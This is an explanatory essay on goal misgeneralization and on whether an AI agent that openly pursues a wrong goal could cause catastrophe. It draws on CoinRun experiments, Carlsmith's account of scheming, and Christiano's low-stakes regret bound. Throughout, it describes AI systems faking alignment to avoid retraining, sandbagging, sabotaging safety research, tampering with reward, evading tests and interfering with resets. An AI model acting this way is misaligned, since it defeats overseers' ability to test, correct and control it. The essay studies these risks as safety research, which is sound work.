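# Could a highly capable AI agent cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goal without hiding it?

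## What it means for a capable agent to pursue the wrong goal openly

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained machine learning system keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. This can happen even if the designers made no mistake in what they rewarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment from February 2026, therefore distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which a developer or user gives the system a goal that only imperfectly represents the real one.

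In many accounts of AI catastrophe, a capable system has the wrong goal and hides it until it can safely act. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, said in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that most of the existential risk from AI (roughly, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss) comes from this kind of hiding. On that view, an AI agent that openly pursues the wrong goal is a much smaller concern. Other researchers doubt that hiding is necessary for a catastrophe.

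### The CoinRun experiment

In the simple video game CoinRun, the player's character starts at the left end of a level, jumps over obstacles, dodges enemies and finishes by touching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. The agent received 10 points for touching the coin and nothing for anything else. It played for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, and the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

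Then the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable spot. The agent ran and jumped as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end of the level. In training, going right had always led to the coin, so the reward had never favoured "get the coin" over "go right", and the agent had learned the simpler of the two. A goal like "go right", which matches the intended goal in training but leads to different behaviour elsewhere, is called a proxy goal. Moving the coin created a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it later meets.

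The agent's behaviour fit both "go right" and "go to the wall", so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to find out which it had learned. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The critic, the part of the program that estimates how much reward lies ahead, had learned a different wrong target in the same training run, even though the reward was correct. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

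In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) repeated the experiment and also tested the agent with the coin made invisible. It scored almost the same as with the coin in view, so it had apparently collected coins only by bumping into them. The original result was slightly weaker, as Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent blind to it would have.

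When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. But they knew which feature to vary because they had designed the experiment to produce this failure.

### Failures of skill and failures of goal

The CoinRun agent could instead have failed through incompetence, by falling into pits or getting stuck. Shah and colleagues showed both kinds of failure in a single agent, whose task was to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world. In training, an expert bot often showed it the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped the expert for a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot around every obstacle and collected one penalty after another, even though it could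 observe its past rewards. Its score ended well below zero, whereas an agent that does nothing usually scores 0 or 1.

A skilled agent with the wrong goal can cause a worse outcome than one that fails to act at all. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) explains why, using the example of an agent that plans with one model that predicts what its actions will lead to and another that scores how good each outcome is. Improving the agent's predictions reduces its mistakes, but if its scoring is skewed, it also gives the agent better plans for reaching the wrong outcome. Ordinary technical progress therefore tends to fix failures caused by a lack of skill but can worsen those caused by a wrong goal.

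Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell the two apart from the outside. Take the path an agent followed and ask how probable it is under two hypotheses. Under the first, the path comes from something that pursues a reward:

P_agent(path) = sum over all candidate rewards R of P(path | R) × prior(R)

Under the other hypothesis, the behaviour comes from a "device", a fixed rule that maps each observation to an action, and the sum runs over all such rules instead. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the agent earns little of the intended reward and P_agent is, on average, larger than the probability under the device hypothesis. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability above 0.999 that a path towards the goal's old position came from a goal-seeker, compared with about 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random. The researchers constructed these paths by hand, and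 they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger worlds.

Shah and colleagues offer a definition that needs no such calculation and covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. In plain steps:

1. Take a system that did well in training, and put it in a new setting.
2. Ask whether it is capable of the intended task there. It counts as capable if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief further training on a small amount of data, would get it to do the task well, compared with the effort of learning the task from scratch.
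3. Look at what it does in the new setting with no tuning at all. Any task it already performs well is a goal its behaviour is consistent with.
4. If the system is capable of the intended task, its behaviour is not consistent with that task, and it is consistent with some other one, the system's goal has misgeneralized.

The test in step 2 excludes agents that merely lack skill, such as one that could not reach a coin in the middle of a level even after some tuning. Shah and colleagues call this test provisional because there is no settled account of what a capability is in a neural network. They also say that a system can pursue a goal without an internal representation of it or a "desire" for it. "Goal" here describes a pattern in behaviour, so saying that an agent has the wrong goal does not require a position on whether it has a mind.

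Misgeneralization and misspecification are harder to tell apart outside games. One of Shah and colleagues' examples is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model that was trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless but gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. It may have learned to be informative from innocent questions and then done the same with harmful ones. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so the training may have rewarded such advice. Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right.

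Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of the idea back to at least 2016, and claim only the first demonstrations in working systems. These experiments don't represent AI in 2026. The CoinRun agent was a small network in an arcade game. Many of the examples were also built to fail, as Shah and colleagues point out, so they give little idea of how often the failure happens in practice. Later work has asked whether researchers can predict the goal an agent will end up with. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach a particular coloured shape in a maze, then trained most of them to reach a second shape. They then recorded which object each agent went for in 276 pairs. A simple ranking of objects predicted the agent's choice in an unseen pair about 90% of the time, and goals from the first stage of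 training persisted through the second. This is still a toy setting, with mazes eight squares by eight, but the results suggest that misgeneralized goals follow patterns that researchers could learn to anticipate.

### Scheming, and what an agent without it lacks

Scheming, or deceptive alignment, means behaving well in training and tests as part of a plan to gain power later. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard toy example. A robot on a small grid plays five rounds. Its designers want it to go to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B. They can alter it only after the first two rounds. If it heads for B immediately, they retrain it and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, they leave it alone and it reaches B in the remaining three rounds. A robot that knows all this and wants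 to reach B as many times as possible therefore does better by pretending to share its designers' goal.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) sets out three requirements for scheming. The system must understand that it is a model in training and what the training rewards. It must care about what happens after the episode, the stretch of activity over which training scores its behaviour. And it must believe that scoring well now will give it or other AIs power later, in a way that serves its goal.

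A misgeneralized goal does not by itself involve any of this. In Carlsmith's example, a model is rewarded for collecting gold coins in an environment where coins are the only gold objects, and it learns to collect gold things in general. If it is then placed where gold cupcakes are easier to reach than coins, it takes the cupcakes and gets less reward. A schemer that also wanted gold things would understand that only coins counted, and would collect coins until nobody could correct it.

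An agent is non-deceptive here if it does not hide its goal from its overseers and has no long-term plan to escape correction. Carlsmith distinguishes three ways a model with a wrong goal can be non-deceptive, some more reassuring than others.

An agent that openly pursues the wrong goal may not understand that anyone is training it, as with the CoinRun agent. Carlsmith worries least about such models, because a system that knows so little about the world can do little to pursue its goal. This case therefore has limited bearing on highly capable agents. Carlsmith expects advanced systems that work on the live internet to understand their situation by default.

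Alternatively, an agent may understand its situation fully but have goals that end with the episode. For example, a model trained to help with scientific research might instead learn to follow its curiosity until the episode is over, even where this is harmful or dishonest. It would do this in a test even though it knew a penalty would follow, because the penalty changes what later versions of the model do, and it has no stake in them. This is less reassuring when episodes are long. If training scores an agent over months of work, the agent may have reason to conceal things halfway through from people who would otherwise shut it down. The length of an episode depends on how far ahead the training process actually pushes the model to look, which may differ from what the designers call an episode.

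The remaining case is an agent whose goals outlast the episode but which does nothing to protect them. Writers on the subject often assume that no such agent will exist because pretending is so obviously useful to it, but Carlsmith is less sure. Training might keep changing the agent's goals however well it performs, or the power it hopes for might never arrive, and in either case pretending would not help it. Carlsmith draws a parallel with people, many of whom understand that evolution selected them for having descendants and have plans that span decades, yet use condoms anyway. Hubinger and colleagues make a related point about their robot, which gains from pretending only if it expects the threat of retraining to go away at some stage.

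An agent that does not hide its goal may still lie. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant, trained before the Covid pandemic, whose learned goal is to book its user's meetings in restaurants. When the user asks for a video call because they fear infection, the assistant replies that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease. This is task-level deception, a lie told to complete the current task and not as part of a longer plan. Anyone who reads the conversation can still see that the assistant prefers restaurants.

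### A goal can be unknown without being hidden

Before Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, an observer could have watched the agent run to the right in all 100,000 training levels without learning which goal it had. The agent hid nothing, but its behaviour in every level was consistent with both reaching the coin and moving right. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that if the training situations are ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that competently pursues the unintended goal in new situations.

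In an extreme example from Shah and colleagues, a flight-booking assistant looks for weights on three features of a flight (cost, number of stops, night travel) that reproduce the past bookings of its user, Alice. Alice's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three features, and stops most of all. The weights 1, −5 and 2 reproduce the same bookings perfectly, although they describe someone who likes expensive night flights. An assistant that settles on those weights will pick the worst flight available once the choices change. Anyone can read the three numbers that make up its wrong goal, but a person who only checks its choices against the old bookings will never discover the error. In a large neural network, the corresponding information is spread over billions of numbers and is far harder to read.

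The dispute depends on how an agent that openly pursues the wrong goal differs from a schemer. A schemer works against the people who examine it, so a clean test result is weak evidence that its goal is sound. An agent that isn't hiding its wrong goal will reveal it in any situation where the intended and learned goals conflict. Somebody still has to think of that situation and create it, however, and the agent won't slip up and give them a clue, because it isn't concealing anything. If the situation first comes up in use rather than in a test, the designers learn about the goal from the damage it does, and perhaps not at once. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agents built on language models, notes that over a long task even a small gap between the intended and the learned goal can affect many later actions before anyone detects it.

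### "Catastrophe" and "on its own"

A catastrophe here means irreversible harm on the scale of a society or larger. An agent that destroys a company's records or takes down a hospital network has caused a serious incident, possibly a deadly one, but not a catastrophe, because people can stop and retrain the agent and society recovers. One of Shah and colleagues' simulated agents felled every tree in its world, and none could grow back, but this was not a catastrophe either, because it harmed no one. The example most writers have in mind is a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. Carlsmith writes in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that "you can't say 'oops' and try again" after a full loss of control.

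A catastrophe could involve the failure of many AI systems. Hubinger and colleagues, using a scenario from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, suppose that societies could probably recover if some AI systems failed, even ones in charge of large infrastructure, but perhaps not if many failed at once. Their scenario concerns deceptive systems, but the same contrast holds for non-deceptive ones.

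"On its own" means without scheming, where scheming is a plan by the agent to conceal its goal until nobody can correct it. Human haste, weak security and commercial pressure may still contribute, since no agent does damage on this scale unless people have given it access to something important or left something important poorly guarded. The definition also excludes an agent that starts out open and becomes a schemer after retraining, because the harm would then come from the scheming, even though a misgeneralized goal came first.

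Early writing on goal misgeneralization rarely separated having a wrong goal from hiding it. Shah and colleagues tell a story, which they call implausible in its details, about a coding system whose learned goal is to have people click the "merge" button that accepts its work. It waits until it is confident that its overseers will not notice, then hacks into other computers, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click. The goal is clearly misgeneralized, but much of the plot depends on concealment, and Shah and colleagues say they expect the worst failures where a model actively tricks people. Langosco and colleagues likewise warned that a system with a wrong goal may come to deceive its operators because deception is useful to it. These papers therefore leave open whether a wrong goal is enough to cause a catastrophe without concealment.

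Researchers disagree about how much danger remains if an agent doesn't hide its wrong goal. Some think very little does, because the agent will reveal the goal in tests or early use, while the harm is small and the designers can still retrain it. Others think a sufficiently capable agent may not meet the situation that exposes its goal until it has the power to do irreversible harm, so people would have no chance to learn from its first serious error. A third view is that no single error need be that large, and that the catastrophe would come from many smaller failures, none of them hidden, that accumulate or set one another off faster than people can correct them.

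## The view that openly displayed wrong goals are found and corrected

Some researchers consider an unhidden wrong goal manageable because they expect people to discover it early. The agent would act on the goal in a test or a minor job, somebody would notice, and further training would correct it while the damage was still small. Carlsmith argues for a version of this view by comparing such agents with schemers, which *Scheming AIs* treats as the most worrying kind of model. In 2023 Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model somewhat more capable than humans, trained by the usual methods on long real-world tasks. If those methods turned out not to produce schemers, Carlsmith would feel "substantially better about AI risk overall".

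Carlsmith's standard of safety is fairly modest, because it requires an AI system to behave well only in the situations it will actually meet, not under every conceivable condition. People can help meet the standard by controlling what the system can access. For example, a model that would take over its own scoring process if it could will do no harm that way as long as nobody gives it the opportunity. Carlsmith has in mind an early generation of systems with roughly human ability, which people could use for safety research before stronger ones arrive. The argument is weaker for agents far more capable than that.

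### Why an agent with nothing to hide fails the test

If developers suspect that the research model has learned to follow its curiosity even where this is harmful or dishonest, they need no special method to test for it, only a task in which curiosity and honesty conflict. For example, they might give the model a task in which it can run the most interesting experiment only by lying to a colleague. If the model's curiosity extends only to the current episode, it will show what Carlsmith calls its "true colors" by lying and running the experiment, which will confirm the developers' suspicion.

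A model that wants to satisfy its curiosity over all time is a harder case, because it might behave well in the test to avoid retraining, as a schemer would. Its behavior while developers can still retrain it is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave once they can't. The writer Holden Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who gave his realm to the daughters who flattered him.

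As Carlsmith argues, though, a long-term goal doesn't always lead a model to pretend. A model that sees no benefit in pretending will probably follow its curiosity in the test, just as the short-sighted model does. So the test can work even on a model with long-term goals, as long as it isn't trying to defeat the test.

Some models might fall between schemers and non-schemers. For example, a model might follow its curiosity most of the time but behave impeccably whenever people ask about its goals or obviously test it, because it wants power later. It isn't a full schemer, since it doesn't aim for high reward in general, but Carlsmith treats it as equivalent to one because it is dangerous in the same way. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim that non-schemers reveal their goals partly true by definition, since any agent that hides its goal from tests to gain power later is counted as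 a schemer. How many capable agents would still count as non-schemers is a separate, empirical question.

The comparison also covers behavior outside tests. A schemer may sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability, for example by failing to find a security flaw that it could later exploit. It may also sabotage safety research while still under human control. Carlsmith thinks an agent with a wrong goal and no plan for a takeover is unlikely to do either.

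This matters a lot if people hope to use early AI systems for safety research. Carlsmith compares two programs that a supervisor with no technical knowledge might accept. One is built to look as impressive as possible and has bugs, while the other is built to embezzle money from the company without the supervisor noticing. The supervisor may miss the problem in either program, but the buggy one will do less damage because nobody designed its faults to cause harm.

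### Honest tests and traps

Testers can probe a model's goals by deceiving it, for instance by faking an opportunity to escape and seeing whether the model takes it. Carlsmith calls this a trap. But a sufficiently capable model may recognise the trap. In the extreme case, a model could behave well until it sees something its makers could not have faked, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factor.

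In an honest test, the testers arrange the model's real options so that revealing its goal is its best strategy, and they don't deceive it. Carlsmith illustrates this with a model that understands its training and wants a high score on the current episode for its own sake. Testers can give it control of every component that assigns the score and watch whether it awards itself the maximum. They can also place it in an episode that really does reward dishonest or harmful behaviour, and give it credible evidence of this. A model that wants the score will then behave that way to get it. But the model may be hard to convince, especially if the same people have set traps for it elsewhere.

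Honest tests are much less reliable with a schemer. The testers don't know what it wants, so they can at best offer something flexible, such as a secure computing cluster that it can use as it likes. The schemer may not want anything it could make there, or it may expect to get far more by waiting until it can escape. The score-seeking model has no reason to wait, because it wants only the score on the current episode.

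Testing for an ordinary misgeneralized goal takes even less ingenuity. Carlsmith observes that most everyday tests of a model's goals are already honest in this sense. For example, Langosco and colleagues tested their CoinRun agent by moving the coin, and they didn't have to persuade the agent of anything.

Testers can also put an AI system through a huge variety of safe situations at computer speed. If they find bad behaviour, they can vary one detail at a time until they know what triggers it, then repeat all the tests after each change to the training. Carlsmith imagines a button that displays a summary of the system's behaviour across every situation that is safe to test. He points out that people judge one another almost entirely by behaviour, although experiments on humans are slow, expensive and subject to ethical limits. AI systems may soon undergo far more behavioural testing than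 people do even for positions of great trust.

A schemer could distort all this data, whereas an open agent would not, though the data may still be incomplete. Carlsmith still thinks the central difficulty is generalizing from situations that are safe to test to dangerous ones.

Carlsmith admits that somebody has to think of the right tests and be willing to spend the time and money to run them. Covering enough situations to reveal every relevant tendency may be very expensive. Carlsmith also notes that some situations are impractical to test, such as tasks that take many months to complete or a world in which somebody has already cured cancer.

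Developers who find a wrong goal may also fail to correct it. If they simply penalise the bad behaviour that a test reveals, they may teach the model to be more careful about when it shows that behaviour. Carlsmith describes a score-seeking model that learns from such a penalty to tamper with its reward only when it thinks people won't find out. Trying to correct an open agent can therefore produce one that conceals its goal, so developers should check what kind of model they have again after the correction.

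An agent might also behave well throughout training with no hidden plan, then go wrong later because it gains new options or reflects on its goals and reinterprets them. Carlsmith accepts that such an agent could eventually try to take over, but worries about it less than about a schemer because it won't have been manipulating tests or sabotaging research beforehand. Carlsmith gives no probability for the remaining risk.

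### Wrong goals that do not survive training or release

Developers can also remove a wrong goal during training, before any dedicated test, by including situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes would lead to different behavior. Carlsmith calls this "mundane" adversarial training because it uses only situations that people can create. In the gold-coin example, adding the gold cupcakes to training would push the model's goal towards coins.

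Training harder on the old situations would not have the same effect. Without the cupcakes, a model that pursues gold things and a model that pursues coins earn exactly the same reward, however strongly training favours the highest scorer. Intense training can weed out a model that wastes time or sometimes chases red objects, but to tell the other two models apart, somebody has to add a gold object that isn't a coin.

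David Wheaton builds a more optimistic argument on the same mechanism. If some training examples would lead an agent with a proxy goal to act differently from one with the intended goal, an agent that openly pursues the proxy loses reward on them, and training shifts its goal towards the intended one. A proxy survives these examples only if the agent hides it. If training contains no such examples, the proxy must match the intended goal almost perfectly across a very diverse set of tasks. Wheaton finds it hard to imagine such a proxy for a system whose training rewards following instructions within ethical limits. The only misaligned machine learning models Wheaton knows of are toy cases, in which researchers deliberately made the proxy match the intended goal perfectly in training.

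Wheaton also thinks hiding is very unlikely because of the order in which a modern system acquires its abilities. Developers first train it to predict huge amounts of text, which gives it a good grasp of what following instructions and acting ethically mean. They train it to pursue goals only afterwards, starting with short tasks. To hide a wrong goal, a system needs one that is long-term and that it can distinguish from the intended goal. A system with a sincere but flawed idea of what its designers want can't fake anything, because it doesn't know that its idea is flawed. Its mistakes reduce its reward, and training improves the idea.

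Wheaton estimates a less than 1% chance that a transformative AI system becomes deceptive by default. Many scenarios of existential catastrophe depend on deceptive alignment, so Wheaton concludes that people should lower their estimates of the overall risk. That conclusion follows for those scenarios, but it doesn't show that an open agent is safe, because writers may simply have worked out the deceptive scenarios in more detail. Wheaton doesn't treat the remaining risk as zero, and recommends shifting effort to governance, systems that pursue reward directly, and dangers that can arise without deception when many AI systems interact.

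The claim that diverse training leaves no room for a near-perfect proxy is the less secure part of the argument. CoinRun showed that the examples in a large training set can all share a feature that nobody thought to vary. This is less likely with a wide range of real tasks than with an arcade game, but it is hard to say how much less likely without knowing which proxies a capable system might find.

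A system that still has a wrong goal after training may not be released, because the wrong goal often makes it bad at its job. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, gives the example of a medical system that learned to treat a ruler in the picture as a sign that a tumour was malignant. Such a system fails to identify malignant tumours when tested on more diverse pictures, so a hospital can reject it without knowing what goal it learned. Hadshar therefore thinks systems that have learned badly wrong goals are unlikely to reach users, insofar as those goals also harm their performance.

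A system with a wrong goal will pass every check before release if that goal produces excellent results in those checks. Hadshar says misspecified goals could cause large-scale harm only if they were subtle enough for people to use the system where the stakes are high, and then diverged extremely from what people intended. The same reasoning applies to misgeneralized goals. A goal that meets both requirements would be unusual, but Hadshar also cites experiments on misspecified goals in which the divergence sometimes appeared very suddenly as agents became more capable.

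Hadshar's October 2023 review found no real-world harm from goal misgeneralization, and all its examples came from demonstrations. But few AI agents had access to anything important at the time. Hadshar also acknowledges that the evidence may have been weak because AI systems were not yet goal-directed enough to show the problem.

### The low-stakes setting

In 2021 Paul Christiano described conditions under which a wrong goal would do little harm even if it got past training and every check before release. In these low-stakes settings, no small number of decisions matters much. The outcome depends on how well the system behaves on average over a period much longer than people need to collect new data and retrain it.

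Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use Christiano's definition in a proposed safety argument for the UK AI Security Institute. It involves three quantities:

- ρ (rho) is the most that any single decision can cost. It is an upper limit on the difference in value between one available choice and another.
- k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. People can train the system on everything that has happened so far before it makes the decision k steps later.
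- T is the total number of decisions the system makes.

If the training objective is perfect, online training could keep the total loss, compared with a system that shares its designers' goals, within

O(ρk√T)

The O means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. This kind of bound is called a regret bound, where "regret" is the difference between what the system achieved and what a better one would have achieved.

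The low-stakes setting is attractive in practice because developers don't have to predict which situations will expose a wrong goal. Distribution shift ordinarily worries developers because they must prepare the system for situations they have not seen, but here they can wait for those situations to arise. The system behaves badly for a while, its bad decisions become training data, and the next version does better. Distribution shift still happens, but the harm is limited to the errors the system makes before it adapts.

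In CoinRun, for example, if the coin moved only after the agent was in use, and each missed coin did very little harm, people could let the agent miss some. Levels with the coin in a new place would then enter the training data, and a small share of such levels is enough to make a large difference. The assumption of a perfect objective fits this case well because the reward was correct from the start.

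Christiano's derivation is short. The simplest version, in which k is 1, runs as follows:

1. Let U_t(y) be the expected value of the whole future if the system makes decision y at step t and an aligned system would make every decision after that.
2. Call the system's actual decision y_t and the aligned decision y*_t. The loss at step t is U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t), which can never exceed ρ.
3. Once the system has made its actual decision at step t, the value of continuing in an aligned way is the same as the value of making the aligned decision at step t + 1. In symbols, U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}) = U_t(y_t). The losses at each step therefore add up exactly to the total loss.
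4. With no retraining, that total could be as large as ρT. If people keep training the system on its recent decisions, standard results about learning during use show that the total grows only in proportion to √T, provided the loss function has a suitable shape.

The definition in step 1 covers permanent damage. Because U_t counts the whole future, a decision that destroys something irreplaceable counts as very harmful even if every later decision is perfect. An agent that could make such a decision would have a large ρ, so its setting would not be low-stakes.

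The bound allows for the worst decision at any step, whatever the reason for it, so it doesn't depend on the agent being open about its goal. Openness should, however, make retraining more reliable. Buhl and colleagues worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain highly rewarded behaviour so that training can't reinforce it. An agent that isn't protecting its goal has no motive to do this.

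Openness also matters if some decisions are far more important than others. A schemer would save its harmful action for the decision where it gains most. An open agent acts on its goal whenever it can, so if minor decisions are more common than major ones, its first errors will probably do little harm. A major decision could still come first by chance.

### A worked example

Let the total value at stake be 1, and ignore the constant factor. Suppose that an agent makes 10,000 decisions, that people can retrain it with a delay of 10 decisions, and that no decision can cost more than 0.00001 of everything at stake. The square root of 10,000 is 100, so the loss is at most about

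0.00001 × 10 × 100 = 0.01

or 1% of the total. With no retraining, the worst possible loss would be 0.00001 × 10,000, or 10%.

If one decision can destroy 0.01 of everything at stake and the other numbers stay the same, the formula gives 0.01 × 10 × 100 = 10, or ten times everything at stake. The loss can't exceed everything at stake, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. This doesn't mean that disaster is likely. The agent might make 10,000 excellent decisions, but the formula gives no reason to expect that.

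| Largest cost of one decision (ρ) | Delay in decisions (k) | Number of decisions (T) | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 10 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.00001 | 100 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 10,000 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000% |

The table shows that a long delay weakens the guarantee as much as a high level of harm per decision does. Multiplying either by 100 raises the bound from 1% to 100%. The delay is measured in decisions, so it depends on the agent's speed. If people take a day to retrain an agent, the delay is 100 times as long for an agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day as for one that makes 10.

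Time in use has a weaker effect, since four times as many decisions only double the possible loss. If the total value at stake also grows fourfold, the share that could be lost halves. Christiano therefore expects the loss to become relatively small when people use a system for long enough.

The picture changes if the training objective is slightly wrong. Buhl and colleagues suppose that the system still makes mistakes in a fraction ε′ of cases after training, and suggest the bound

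O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

The new term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, because more training towards a flawed objective doesn't remove the flaw. In the first example, an error rate of 1% adds only 0.1% to the loss. After a million decisions, with the same total at stake, both terms reach 10%, and beyond that the flaw in the objective accounts for most of the possible loss.

### Making the stakes low in practice

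People can build a low-stakes setting. Buhl and colleagues describe one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question, and the agent works on it for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, which might replace one or two weeks of human labour. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre.

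Two AI systems debate whether each action the agent takes in this setting was right. A simulated human judge decides the winner, and the developers retrain the agent on the results at regular intervals. The finished paper goes through several more debates, and the developers use it only if it passes all of them.

The safety argument then compares the number of errors the agent is likely to make with the number needed to sabotage the research. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in one run and gets one in a thousand wrong, it will make about 10 errors, so a form of sabotage that needs at least 100 would be very unlikely to succeed. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as it could be, because they cannot tell which errors the debates will miss. An agent with an ordinary misgeneralized goal should do less harm than this assumption implies, since its errors would not be coordinated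 towards sabotage.

The calculation fails if errors can build up across runs. An agent might interfere with the reset, or copies of the same underlying system might coordinate without communicating. Retraining could also make the agent more capable, so it needs fewer bad actions to do the same damage. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues didn't think anyone could yet make a strong safety argument this way, mainly because several of the required techniques did not exist.

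### What the bound takes for granted

The mathematical guarantee holds only for convex loss functions. A convex function is shaped like a single bowl, so moving downhill always leads towards the lowest point. The loss functions of neural networks are not convex, and training can get stuck. Christiano still expects something like the bound to hold. A training method that fails to find the best model handicaps aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the sensible comparison is with the best aligned system that training could actually find. The experiments Christiano knew of in 2021 were broadly consistent with this. It is reasonable to expect the formula to roughly hold for a modern AI agent, but this has not been proven.

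People also can't specify a perfect objective, because scoring a decision correctly would require knowing consequences that may not appear for years. Christiano accepts this and aims for a weaker result, in which the system does as well as an aligned one, judged by the best expectations available at the time.

Low regret, meaning a small shortfall from the best possible performance, doesn't by itself show that an outcome is good. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that this kind of measure can't distinguish a disappointing outcome from a catastrophic one. They instead start from the value the world would have had without the agent, and judge how bad an outcome is by how far it falls from there towards a world that bears no relation to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves people worse off than no robot would,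 but the loss is very small on that scale.

Christiano's bound measures loss against an aligned system, so it calls for the same caution. Suppose an aligned agent would raise the total value by 5%. An agent that falls short of it by 1% of the total still leaves people better off than no agent would. If the aligned agent would add only 0.5%, the same shortfall leaves people worse off than no agent would, though still far from a catastrophe.

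Some researchers have tried to drop the requirement that every error be small. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) presents an agent that can ask a human mentor for help. Under standard assumptions about learning during use, the agent performs nearly as well as the mentor even when some errors are irreparable, and it gradually becomes self-sufficient. This approach suits a surgical robot working beside an experienced surgeon, but it offers less protection when no human knows how to do the agent's task safely.

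The most demanding assumption in Christiano's setting is that the world's AI systems cannot quickly seize resources from people or corrupt the process that retrains them. If they try, people go on collecting data and retraining them, and the behaviour changes before anything irreversible happens. Christiano adds that the situation could still deteriorate slowly, through many small changes that people don't understand. An agent able to disable its own retraining would make the delay k unlimited, and one able to seize a large share of the world's resources would make ρ enormous. Buhl and colleagues think the low-stakes condition probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

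## The view that a capable agent's first serious error can be irreversible

Christiano's low-stakes bound offers no protection once a single decision can do permanent damage, because people can't retrain an agent that has already taken away their ability to do so. Some researchers expect highly capable agents to face such decisions eventually. They think an agent that isn't hiding anything could still choose wrongly, and that its earlier good behaviour might give people little warning. Carlsmith finds non-schemers much less worrying than schemers, but he also describes this concern in detail.

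### Safe and dangerous inputs

Carlsmith divides the inputs an AI system can meet into safe and dangerous ones, where an input is the system's whole situation, including its tools, its surroundings and what has happened so far. On a safe input, even the worst action open to the system is tolerable. On a dangerous input, one of its options has a real chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and people are relying on the system not to choose it.

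A system can meet dangerous inputs before release, for example in a training environment that it could copy itself out of. After release, it meets only safe inputs if people watch it closely enough to block anything serious. Which inputs are dangerous also depends on the system's abilities. An ordinary conversation could be dangerous if the system is extremely good at manipulating people, and running on an ordinary computer network could be dangerous if the system is extremely good at hacking. As systems become more capable, people therefore have fewer safe situations in which to test them, and eventually they might have none.

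To test a system on a dangerous input, people would have to give it a real chance to cause a catastrophe. If it failed the test, the catastrophe would already have happened. They must instead infer how it will behave on dangerous inputs from how it behaves on safe ones, and they have to be right the first time. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". The problem recurs with each more capable system. However, a first success would be some evidence that the method works, and people could use that safe system to help make the next one safe.

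Getting something right the first time isn't always hard. Carlsmith (2025) said in a talk that he is confident his friend Bob wouldn't shoot him if he handed Bob a gun, even though Bob has never had the chance. Engineers landed people on the moon on the first attempt, after testing everything they could beforehand.

But several things make an AI system harder to predict than Bob. People may not be able to tell whether a superhuman system is behaving well, even on a safe input. Even if they see it behaving badly, they may fail to train the behaviour away. They can't create some of the situations they want to test, and they can't read its internal workings in much detail. It may also be trying to mislead them. Only the last difficulty disappears if the agent isn't hiding anything.

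### How good behaviour can fail without any pretence

Carlsmith breaks the job of giving an AI system safe motivations into four steps:

1. Get the system to follow instructions on safe inputs.
2. Make sure that it isn't faking this good behaviour.
3. Make sure that the behaviour carries over to dangerous inputs.
4. Give it instructions that rule out seizing power.

An agent that doesn't hide its goal belongs to step 3, where developers have succeeded at the first two steps and nobody is trying to fool them. Carlsmith calls the knowledge they would need at this step the science of non-adversarial generalization. In the talk, he illustrated three ways good behaviour might break down here.

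An agent might be corrupted by power. Many people sincerely believe that they would never do anything corrupt as president, and some of them would be wrong. An agent could likewise show no interest in power until it has a good way of getting it, and then go after it. Asking the agent beforehand wouldn't help, because it would honestly report that it had no intention of seeking power.

New options might also reveal that the agent's good behaviour was narrower than it looked. Suppose an agent has never stolen, but only because stealing has always required breaking a mechanical lock, which it refuses to do. If it doesn't object to breaking electronic locks, it will steal when it first encounters one. This is the CoinRun problem again, since "never steal" and "never break a mechanical lock" lead to the same behaviour in every situation the agent has encountered so far.

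The agent might also change because it learns something or thinks harder. Carlsmith imagines a system that behaves well because of something like a religious belief that God will punish it otherwise. When it works out that the belief is false, it loses that reason for behaving well.

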